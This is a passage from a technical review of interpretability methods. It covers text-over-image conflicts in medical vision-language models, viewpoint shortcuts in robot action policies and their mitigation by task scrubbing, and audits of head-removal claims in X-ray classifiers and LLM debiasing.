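Head B has nothing to do with the sentence, but removing it makes it look like part of the problem. If "yes" and "no" are right equally often, its effects cancel out in the average. The improvement on both kinds of question in VQA-RAD suggests that heads like B don't explain the main result.

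Three other assumptions behind activation patching matter more. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability research should state the assumptions behind its causal claims, lists them: the chosen components must account for all causal routes, patching must not activate dormant routes, and the metric must capture the property of interest. The first assumption clearly fails when the sentence comes just before the answer, since Hulu-Med-4B still follows the sentence 70% of the time.

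Part of the remaining influence may pass through the feed-forward blocks, which the search for attention heads did not cover. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports that replacing these blocks' output at the depth where the model's answer becomes fixed changed 73.3% of the text-following answers in a Qwen model and 23.4% in LLaVA.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and tests on new examples. *CRAFT* includes both ablation and such tests, and they support its claim about the selected heads better than the causal diagram does. They don't explain why the models learned to rely on the text, because the interventions act on activations. As the paper acknowledges, they don't address the process that generated the data.

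### When the image contradicts expectations

*CRAFT*'s diagram also includes the medical knowledge stored in the model's weights, but its experiments don't vary that knowledge. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between an image and a model's prior knowledge, using everyday subjects. Its benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 examples, such as a picture of the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. To pass, the model must prefer "desert" when prompted to consider only the image and "cityscape" when prompted to ignore it.

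They tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, all with at most 9 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the six models. The first column is the published score, and the others follow from the accuracies for each instruction.

| | Right under both | Image's answer both times | Expected answer both times | Wrong under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with instruction | 14.7% | 31.0% | 54.2% | 0.1% |
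| Fine-tuned, with instruction | 52.7% | 9.8% | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| Steered, without instruction | 37.7% | 17.0% | 39.9% | 5.4% |

The unchanged models gave the same answer under both instructions in 85% of cases. Their answers tended to match the image on questions about colour and size, but to match learned expectations on questions about surroundings, counts and weight. Lietzow and colleagues also found that models tended to follow the image on colour. When they showed five models a recoloured object and asked for its usual colour, accuracy was between 18% and 56%.

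Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,136 examples from a single category covering surroundings and similar facts. The ability to follow the instruction carried over well to colour, but less well to counting and hardly at all to weight, both of which require the model to work out the answer from the image. After training, the models were still better at ignoring the image (up from 68.9% to 88.4%) than at relying on it (up from 45.7% to 62.5%).

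To locate the trade-off, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model with one instruction and replaced its attention outputs at the last token with those from a run with the other instruction. The answer switched when they patched a band of middle to upper layers in each model. The widest band was layers 10 to 21 of Qwen3.5-4B. They didn't patch the models that hadn't been fine-tuned, because these followed both instructions on too few examples. Both runs use the same image, so the bands show where a fine-tuned model applies the instruction, which isn't necessarily where visual evidence enters the answer.

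Patching a single token position can miss evidence carried by the image tokens. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) took activations from a picture of an object in its usual colour, such as a yellow banana, and inserted them into the model's runs on a recoloured version. Patching only the last token changed 0 to 1% of answers from the colour shown in the recoloured picture to the usual colour. Patching all tokens changed 60 to 84%, and nearly all of this effect came from the image tokens.

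Depth may explain the difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the average depths they report put their patches roughly 40% of the way through the network. Vankadaru and DuTell found that visual evidence reaches the answer position in these models about 57 to 58% of the way through. *CRAFT*'s eight-token window can likewise reveal a layer's role only once the sentence's influence has reached those tokens.

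### A vector that shifts reliance on the image

Li and colleagues then learned a single direction *u*, of length one, in the last token's activation *h*. They set the activation's component along this direction to a chosen value *c*:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u.$$

One value of *c* makes the model rely on the image and another makes it rely on prior knowledge. The researchers learned *u* with the fine-tuned models but applied it to the unchanged ones, without any instruction in the prompt. The share of examples with both answers right rose from 14.7% to 37.7%, whereas a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. The unchanged models can evidently respond to this direction even though they rarely follow the written instruction. Someone still has to decide when to trust the image and choose *c* accordingly, which is the difficult part in a clinic.

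The researchers also replaced each picture with a sentence that states the same fact. When told to follow the sentence, the unchanged models did so 73.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the picture. They could ignore the two about equally well (69.5% and 68.9%). Li and colleagues point out that the comparison favours text because the sentence gives the answer outright. The misleading sentences in *CRAFT* have the same advantage over the radiograph.

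Li and colleagues say the models perceive the unusual details but fail to use them. They trained a decoder to redraw pictures from the last layer's image tokens, and annotators could see the unusual number of legs in 93 to 98% of the redrawn animals. This shows that those tokens still contain the information. But no later layer uses them, so the result doesn't show that the information was ever available where the model forms its answer.

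Directly strengthening the image's influence has worked less well. Vankadaru and DuTell selected the 20 attention heads in each of their models that push most strongly towards the answer the image supports. Removing these heads reversed between 1.8% and 25.2% of the decisions that had followed the image. Amplifying them corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which prior knowledge had overridden the image. Neither steering attention nor adding a direction to the activations corrected these errors on natural photographs.

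## Robot policies: a visual cue that overrides the instruction

Robots often act on what the camera shows and ignore the instruction, the opposite of the medical cases, where a sentence overrode the image. The models that control them, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, an instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and output movements.

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open robot policy. An image-text model processes 64 tokens per camera frame, the words of the instruction, and one token for the robot's state. A second transformer, the action expert, has one token for each step of a short sequence of movements. The action expert starts from random noise and turns it into movements over several rounds, using attention to draw on the image-text model. *π0* (2024) describes a larger model of the same name, which adds an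 action expert with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, an image-text model with 3 billion.

### When the scene gives away the task

Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so a given scene often appears in the training data with only one task. A model can then predict the right movements without using the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), π0 learned one instruction from one camera viewpoint and another instruction from a second viewpoint. When the researchers gave it the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction.

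Xing and colleagues measure the link between viewpoint and task with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if the viewpoint determines the task. For two equally large sets of demonstrations that share no tasks or viewpoints, it equals 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each set. With one task and one viewpoint per set, *C* is 0 and the value is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints per set, varied independently, *C* is 4 and the value falls to 0.5. Sharing tasks or viewpoints between the sets also weakens the link. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, π0's success rate on the swapped combinations rose from 20% to 75%.

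Standard tests can hide a policy's reliance on visual cues over instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% with the instruction. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 51.7% of the time without the instruction and 96.9% with it. In the part of LIBERO where every task has the same scene, success without instructions was at most 10.2%.

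The models encode the instruction even when they don't follow it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Four models still targeted the scene's usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, although a simple classifier could recover the requested object from their activations.

### Crossing two tasks with two viewpoints

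*When Listening Becomes Easier*, published in October 2026, traces this failure through the models' layers. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues fine-tuned several models on two LIBERO tasks that involve picking up a bowl. In training, task A always came with viewpoint A and task B with viewpoint B. They then tested the models on crossed pairs, such as instruction A with viewpoint B. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed episodes in which the gripper is closer to the wrong bowl when it first closes.

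The comparison covered π0, π0.5, SmolVLA and four variants of SmolVLA. One variant had an untrained action expert, and the others had different image-text models. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 followed the viewpoint in 99% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 100%, while SmolVLA never did. Among the variants, the one with PaliGemma, which π0 also uses, was the most prone to the shortcut. The variant with Qwen2.5-VL also did badly, although Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the image-text models.

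A policy can avoid the shortcut and still fail to follow the instruction. SmolVLA completed only 10% of the crossed tasks, so it mostly failed in some other way. Results varied between training runs. The variant with an untrained action expert showed no shortcut behaviour in the first comparison, but its shortcut rate averaged 17% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

### Measuring the shortcut without moving the robot

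To see the shortcut inside a model, Gerigk and colleagues average the action tokens' activations in the last layer into one vector, *h*. They compute the average of *h* for each trained combination and then check which average a crossed case resembles more. For instruction A from viewpoint B, *c*_task is the average for task A from viewpoint A, and *c*_cue is the average for task B from viewpoint B. The action margin is

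$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

The margin ranges from −1, when *h* equals the instructed task's average, to +1, when *h* equals the cue's average. If the two averages are 10 units apart, and *h* is 8 units from the instructed task's average and 4 from the cue's, the margin is 0.4.

Ranking the 21 combinations of seven models and three viewpoint differences by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83). Computing the margin takes much less work than running the robot because it uses only the first camera frame of each demonstration. But the researcher must already know the cue and have examples of both tasks.

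### Attention knockout, layer by layer

The researchers then used attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced for text models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The method sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that one group of tokens can't attend to another. Unlike activation patching, it needs only one input.

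In each layer, Gerigk and colleagues stopped the action tokens from reading one source at a time: the image, the instruction, the robot's state or the other action tokens. The effect of a source is

$$\Delta m = m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{knockout}}.$$

Suppose the normal margin is 0.4. If blocking the image in layer 3 lowers the margin to 0.1, the effect is +0.3, so the image moves the representation towards the cue in that layer. If blocking the instruction in layer 12 raises the margin to 0.6, the effect is −0.2, so the instruction was correcting the shortcut there.

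In π0, SmolVLA and the SmolVLA variant with an older image-text model, visual information pushed the action representation towards the cue in early layers. In later layers, the instruction and the exchange between action tokens could push the representation back towards the instructed task. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA, where it came mainly from the instruction. It was weak in the shortcut-prone models, where some effects in later layers also pushed towards the cue.

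The final error therefore depends on how strongly the cue enters and how much of it later layers undo. If two models add the same amount of cue information in their early layers but only one corrects it later, a trace limited to the early layers would make them look equally vulnerable. Keeping the sign of each effect at every depth helps distinguish them. However, the evidence for this pattern comes from only three models, and effects measured one layer at a time need not add up to the final margin.

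### What else changes when attention is blocked

Because attention weights must sum to one, blocking one source strengthens the rest. *WISH* (2026), a method for explaining image-text models, derives the new weights. If *R* is the blocked set, every other token *k* gets

$$\alpha'_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} \alpha_j}.$$

With invented weights for the four sources:

| | Image | Instruction | Robot state | Action tokens |
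|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Image blocked | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Instruction blocked | 0.67 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Blocking the image multiplies the instruction's weight by 2.5. If the instruction favours the right task, this increase alone lowers the margin, and the formula for Δ*m* counts the whole change in margin as the image's effect. Blocking the instruction has a much smaller side effect, since it raises the other weights by only 11%.

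In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used two methods to remove the token that marks the start of π0.5's input. Blocking attention to it changed the planned movements by a median of 0.036. Setting its value vector to zero while keeping all attention weights fixed changed them by 0.238, more than six times as much. Applying both methods to the viewpoint test would show how much of the trace depends on the redistribution of attention.

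Redistribution of attention can also hide a source. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0 produce an output of 1. Blocking either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. In a robot model, this could happen if both the image tokens and the instruction tokens carry information about the viewpoint.

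Geva and colleagues point out that information may also have passed in an earlier layer, so they blocked several layers at once. In GPT-2, blocking the words that express a relation, such as "is owned by", across nine layers lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, but blocking them in a single layer had no noticeable effect. Gerigk and colleagues blocked single layers, so a value near zero in their trace doesn't show that a source is irrelevant.

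### Language share

To follow the balance between instruction and viewpoint during training, Gerigk and colleagues define a second measure. They draw a line between the average representations of the two trained combinations and measure two shifts along it. *S_L* is the average shift when the instruction changes from B to A and the images stay the same. *S_V* is the average shift when the viewpoint changes from B to A and the instruction stays the same. Then

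$$\text{language share} = \frac{|S_L|}{|S_L| + |S_V|}.$$

The table gives invented positions along the line.

| | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint A | 10 | 7 |
| Viewpoint B | 1 | 0 |

Changing the instruction shifts the position by 3 from viewpoint A and by 1 from viewpoint B, so *S_L*, the average, is 2. Changing the viewpoint shifts it by 9 or 7, depending on the instruction, so *S_V* is 8. The language share is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2.

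This measure overlaps heavily with the action margin. The two crossed cases, at positions 1 and 7, have margins of 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. The average margin is 1 minus twice the language share whenever the crossed cases lie on the line between the two averages and both viewpoints are equally common. The two measures therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence that a model follows instructions.

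### Scrubbing the cue during training

Task scrubbing, the remedy in the study, acts during training. A small classifier tries to guess the task from the average of the visual tokens, just before they enter the language model or action expert. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where *w* sets the strength. The classifier learns to reduce its error, but the training reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the visual part of the model, which therefore learns to make the guess harder. SmolVLA's visual part is normally frozen, so the researchers added a small trainable adapter.

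The table shows the results at the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs. MiniVLA predicts movements as tokens, without an action expert.

| Before → after scrubbing | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Success, trained combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, older image-text model | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA, untrained action expert | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 34% → 66% |
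| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of the three runs. SmolVLA's gain can't come from removing shortcuts, because the model had none by this measure. Some of the gain may come from the adapter, which can't be ruled out because the study reports no run with the adapter alone. The figures for crossed cases are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose *w* for each model partly by its success on those cases.

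The method also worked with other cues. In a second simulator, where the background colour indicated the task, π0's crossed success rose from 0% to 62%, though its success on trained combinations fell from 94% to 85%. On a real robot, cup colour and a towel in the background together indicated the task. Crossed success there rose from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for the variant with the older image-text model. These real-robot results come from one training run per condition.

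Language share rose sharply with scrubbing, while in ordinary training it rose too little or fell. Classifiers trained on the finished models could still predict the task from the visual tokens. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that scrubbing continually changes how the visual tokens represent the task, so the instruction becomes the steadier signal to learn from. They did not repeat the knockouts on scrubbed models, so it is unknown whether less of the cue enters in early layers or whether later layers correct more of it.

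A simpler alternative penalised the action tokens' attention to the image. It raised language share above 90% in every model tested and worked almost as well as scrubbing for SmolVLA, with 67% crossed success. But π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%. The researchers take this as evidence that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure. The result also counts against language share, which measures shifts in the representation rather than attention. Language share may be misleading here because it uses only the first frame, before the robot has moved.

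### When the instruction carries the shortcut

Making a model rely more on language helps only if the instruction leads to the right movement. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object and kept the instruction the same. All six models they tested usually reached for the object's training position. When they changed the instruction instead, π0 and usually π0.5 went to the newly requested object's training position, so the words had become linked to a location. SmolVLA kept doing the scene's original task, although it had resisted the viewpoint cue in Gerigk and colleagues' test, so resistance to one cue evidently doesn't carry over to others.

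In π0.5, the instruction can affect the robot's movements through the image tokens or by reaching the action tokens directly. With neither route blocked, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route from the instruction to the image tokens reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route to the action tokens raised it to 64. The image tokens therefore carry useful information from the instruction, which complicates any trace that treats everything at an image position as visual.

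With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had likewise found in *VLA-Trace* that blocking it changed π0.5's success by at most 1.5 points in three of LIBERO's four parts. The route looks unnecessary in familiar scenes and does harm only when the object moves.

Zhang, Li and colleagues used the two routes to correct movements without retraining. At each round of refinement, they compare the normal prediction *v* with predictions made while one route is blocked. The differences estimate the contribution through the image, *v_g*, and the direct contribution, *v_d*. The corrected prediction is

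$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

On one set of tasks with moved objects, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little specific attention to the right object in the image.

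## Two audits in which removing the located heads did not help

Removing the located heads brought no benefit in two audits of single-modality models. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied image-only classifiers, and Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, studied text-only language models. Both tested the same procedure as the earlier multimodal cases: locate the attention heads that seem to carry an unwanted cue, remove them, and measure what happens to the output. In those earlier cases, removing background heads improved CLIP's worst-group accuracy, but in LLaVA the size of a layer's effect was a doubtful guide to good targets, with a reported correlation of 0.33.

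### A head that attends to the corner of an X-ray

Chest X-rays often have text in a corner, such as a hospital code. If some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, a classifier can learn to rely on the code instead of the lungs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for a head that attends to such text in ViT-Base/16. This image transformer has 144 heads, was trained on ordinary photographs, and divides each image into 196 patches.

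They recorded how much attention each head gives to each patch when it updates the class token. On the first X-ray they examined, which has "D CLINO" in the top left corner, head 10 in layer 8 gave 34.6% of its attention to a single corner patch, 68 times what the patch would get if attention were spread evenly. No other head gave more than 12.4% to any one patch.

They then took 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and divided the head's average attention to the nine corner patches by its average attention to 36 central patches, which represent the lungs. The researchers call an image spurious if this ratio is above 2, as it was for 123 images (62%). The share was 79% for 200 X-rays from another collection. For similar heads in two other image transformers, the shares were 88% and 80%.

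The 34.6% figure comes from the first X-ray alone, although the paper describes the head as placing that share of its attention on annotations in 62% of the images. Across the 123 images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% on average, compared with 4.6% if attention were spread evenly. The researchers also grouped the images by the head's attention rather than by whether the corner contains text, so an X-ray with text the head doesn't attend to would count as normal.

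### Why a grey mask misleads

Muhumuza and Kalenzi first tested whether the text draws the head's attention by covering the corner with a square of average grey. Attention to the lungs rose 7.8-fold, but attention to the corner also rose. A flat grey square stands out on an X-ray, so the mask replaced one conspicuous object with another.

This is a general problem with masks. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of photographs and found that a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier, began to label the photographs as "maze" or "crossword puzzle", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. A vision transformer allows a cleaner method, which is to drop the tokens for the hidden region and run the network on the rest. That method could not have measured attention to the corner, because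 the corner tokens would be gone.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi instead used inpainting, which fills the region with texture that matches its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images, and attention to the lungs rose in 140. On average, attention to the lungs rose to 1.52 times its original level in the spurious images and hardly changed in the others (0.99 times).

Inpainting can fail in a different way. In *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), a mask that did not quite cover three rose hips left traces of them at its edge, from which the inpainting model painted them back in. Widening the mask solved the problem. The choice of inpainting model also matters. On a measure of how far edited pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, a recent model scored 6.7, flat colours 30.5 and an older inpainting model 56.5.

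The shift in attention on the X-rays is also weaker evidence than it looks. Attention that leaves the corner has to go to other patches, and if the average 15% spread over them proportionally, attention to the lungs would rise about 1.17-fold without any special link between text and lungs. The spurious group also consists of images with unusually little attention to the lungs relative to the corner, so almost any edit that redistributes attention will tend to increase attention to the lungs in that group. The paper doesn't report a control that inpaints an equally large region elsewhere, which would show how much of the increase is specific to the corner.

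The experiment also doesn't show that the head reads text. Inpainting removes contrast along with the letters, and the head attended to the grey square even though it contained no letters. The spurious images also had more contrast in the corner than the other images did. The paper calls the head both an "annotation-reader" and a "corner-contrast detector", and the second description fits the evidence better.

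### Removing the head changed little

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then audited two classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The first chooses among five labels, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and the second detects only pneumonia. If corner text influenced the diagnosis through the located head, setting the head's output to zero should change more diagnoses for the spurious images than for the others.

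| Heads removed | Diagnoses changed, spurious images | Diagnoses changed, other images | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located head, first classifier | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Located head and two others, first classifier | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Located head, second classifier | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in any of the three tests. But with only 123 and 77 images, the tests could have missed a moderate effect. Rough 95% confidence intervals for the difference run from −7 to +6 percentage points in the first row and from −11 to +7 in the second.

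The paper doesn't report whether the changed diagnoses were more or less accurate, or how many diagnoses change when random heads are removed. It also gives no attention figures for these two classifiers, so it is unclear whether the head still attends to the corner after fine-tuning.

The test with three heads adds less evidence than it seems to. The researchers say all three heads carry the annotation signal, but they chose the two extra heads because they concentrated their attention on few patches, not because those patches were in the corner. Neither extra head gave more than about 9% of its attention to any one patch, which the paper describes as comparable to many unfocused heads.

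### Redundant or unused?

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier encodes the annotation redundantly, so other components still supply the information after the three heads are removed. They reject the alternative that the signal is too weak to matter, because masking and inpainting had confirmed the signal. But masking and inpainting confirmed only where the head attends, not what it passes on or whether later layers use it.

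In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but removing one had a large effect there and removing the other did not. The X-ray classifier may likewise attend to the text without using it. Removing the head can't distinguish this from redundancy, but other experiments can:

| Experiment | If other components carry the same information | If the classifier does not use the text |
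|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | little change | little change |
| Change the text in the image | diagnosis shifts | diagnosis stays the same |
| Remove the head, then test the remaining heads | some matter more than before | none matter more than before |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not report the second experiment. They had already inpainted the corners of all 200 images, but they reported only attention results for these images. Running the classifier once on each edited image would have shown whether its diagnoses depend on the text.

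Their fine-tuning experiment leaves the same ambiguity. They retrained all the layers of ViT-Base/16 on 200 X-rays, and 121 of the 123 spurious images stayed spurious. The total rose to 125, which they take as a sign that training may reinforce the shortcut. An increase of two images is too small to show this, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. A head that the classifier doesn't use would also survive fine-tuning, because changing it would do little to reduce the training loss.

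DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had run the missing test on convolutional networks that detect COVID-19. They swapped the text markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. The swap lowered the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the first image and raised them by 13.85 for the second, multiplying the second image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's log-odds as much, and only about four raised the second's as much.

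Relying on the markers would have helped these networks in training, because their positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Muhumuza and Kalenzi took their 200 X-rays from the same collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images, but the classifiers they edited were trained on other data. The corner text in the 200 images may therefore never have helped these classifiers predict anything.

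*RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that can make the opposite edit, adding or removing a disease in a chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the image the same. This tests whether the diagnosis changes when the lungs change but the annotation doesn't.

### Testing for redundancy directly

The third experiment in the table resembles a method for text models that Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. It measures how much a head *u* matters before and after the removal of a set of heads *S*:

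$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ while } S \text{ is present}.$$

A backup head has a small effect while *S* is working and a large effect once *S* is removed, whereas an irrelevant head has a small effect in both cases.

The test used a known case in GPT-2 small, where the model has to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three heads normally supply the name, but removing them lowers the score by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together lowers the score 1.9 times as much as the sum of their separate effects. The growth score ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model.

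As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the ones that most closely matched the original three in depth and in the damage their removal causes. Removing these instead of the original three lowered the figure to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of those particular heads, not to damage in general. One could apply this to the X-ray classifier by removing head 10 in layer 8 and looking for heads whose removal then has a larger effect on images with corner text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) adds that backups usually compensate only partly, so removing even a redundant head should change the scores slightly.

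### What a "bias head" responds to

Muhumuza and Kalenzi's experiments do not settle whether the located head matters to the diagnosis. Alam's audit is about the more basic question of whether the score used to select heads measures the intended property at all.

The audit examines a method from *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025). Han and colleagues asked language models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, either with a request for a direct answer or with "Let's think step by step". A second language model judged each answer fair or unfair, and refusing to choose counted as fair. They then scored each head by

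$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[\max\left(0,\; a_r^h \cdot \bar{v}\right)\right]^2,$$

where *R* is the set of tokens in the answer, *a* is the head's output at a token, and *v̄* is an average vector for the first few tokens of the answer. Heads that scored high on unfair answers but not on fair ones counted as bias heads, and the method set their outputs to zero.

Han and colleagues reported 49.4% less unfairness with direct answers and 40.3% less with step-by-step answers. In single-question tests with direct answers, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were unfair fell from 57.9% to 28.5%, while removing random heads raised it to 68.1%. They described the loss of general ability as minimal, although Llama's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%.

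Alam repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 60 questions to find the heads. The difference between direct and step-by-step answers reappeared. In Qwen, 80% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 22.5% of step-by-step answers.

To check what the scores measure, Alam made a second map of the heads from the same data, contrasting long answers with short ones and ignoring fairness. The two maps correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads with high scores for unfair answers also tended to have high scores for short ones. This could happen because naming a group takes few words, while declining to choose usually takes more. Four further controls also pointed to length, but all of them used data in which unfair answers were nearly always short.

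### Varying length separately

Alam then broke this link by asking Qwen the same 60 questions with two more prompts. One asked for a choice followed by a detailed explanation, which produced long unfair answers. The other asked for one short sentence, which produced short fair ones. The table shows how the score from the same ten selected heads correlates with length and with the unfair label within each prompt.

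| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Step by step | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Long explanation | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | +0.73 |

Across all four prompts, the correlation with length was still −0.76, but the correlations within individual prompts were inconsistent, even in sign. The pooled correlation came mostly from differences between prompts, whose average answer lengths ranged from about 10 to 384 tokens.

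The one-sentence answers hardly vary in length, so a weak correlation with length is unsurprising among them. The score still separated fair from unfair answers there, which is stronger evidence against length as the explanation. The effects of the prompts also didn't follow answer length. In a regression, the one-sentence prompt (10 tokens per answer) and the step-by-step prompt (384 tokens) both raised the score, while the prompt for a long explanation (165 tokens) lowered it. Length can't explain the map, though it may still play some part, especially in direct answers.

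The choice among the four prompts alone explains 64% of the variation in the score. Length and the unfair label together explain 52%. The prompts differ in wording, instruction position and requested format, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

The strong correlation with the unfair label also doesn't establish that the heads carry bias. Under Alam's labelling rule, an answer can be unfair only if it names one of the groups. Among the one-sentence answers, the unfair label matched the presence of a group name in 59 of 60 cases. A head that responds to words such as "men" and "women" would therefore look the same in these data as a head that responds to prejudice.

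### Ten random sets and a positive control

Alam used 80 new questions for the removal test. Among classifiable answers, 76.2% of Qwen's and 70.8% of Llama's were unfair. Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the vector *v̄* comes from, so Alam tried two versions of the score, which share few heads.

For each model, Alam drew ten comparison sets, replacing each selected head with a random head from the same layer to rule out differences in depth, as in Yasser and colleagues' control for CLIP. Alam excluded sets that made more than 20% of the answers impossible to classify. The share of unfair answers ranged from 64.1% to 100% across the nine remaining sets in Qwen, and from 60.3% to 88.6% across the eight in Llama. Because random sets vary this much, a comparison with only one of them is weak evidence about whether the selected heads are special.

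Alam also ran a positive control to check that the experiment could detect an effect if there was one. The control used the same score in reverse, selecting heads that scored high on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Most fair answers are refusals to choose, so removing these heads might make the model refuse less often.

| Answers that changed (unfair to fair / fair to unfair) | "Bias" heads removed | "Fair" heads removed |
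|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first version | 1 / 2 | 0 / 8 |
| Qwen, second version | 0 / 8 | 1 / 8 |
| Llama, first version | excluded | 0 / 13 or 0 / 16 |
| Llama, second version | 3 / 11 | 0 / 13 or 0 / 16 |

The last column gives both Llama results because they differ by version, with 16 answers becoming unfair under the first and 13 under the second. The experiment could evidently detect a change with 80 questions, so sample size alone does not explain why removing the "bias" heads did not help. None of the usable "bias" sets reduced unfairness, and two of the three increased it by a net eight answers.

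The positive control provides less evidence about the heads themselves, because three of the random sets in Qwen also made the model refuse significantly less often, and one of them eliminated all 19 refusals. The effect of removing the "fair" heads fell outside the random range only in Llama. With the second version of the score in Qwen, removing "bias" heads and removing "fair" heads had almost the same effect. Alam suggests that the score may pick out heads involved in refusing, whichever way one applies it.

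The abstract's claim that no tested set of heads reduces unfairness is true of the selected sets but not of the random ones. Two random sets in Qwen significantly raised the number of refusals, from 19 to 27. A researcher who happened to select one of these sets could have reported a successful repair.

Changing the prompt had a far larger effect than removing heads. The questions normally came with a persona that encourages biased answers. On a set of 61 questions, dropping the persona reduced Qwen's rate of unfair answers from 96.7% to 18.0%.

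Alam's version differs from the original, so its results don't completely rule out that the method works as first described. It used 60 questions to find the heads instead of drawing on a pool of 2,516, compressed the models to 4-bit precision, and replaced the judging model with a rule. The rule's judgments matched a human annotator's on 86.7% of 120 sampled answers.

### When broken output looks fair

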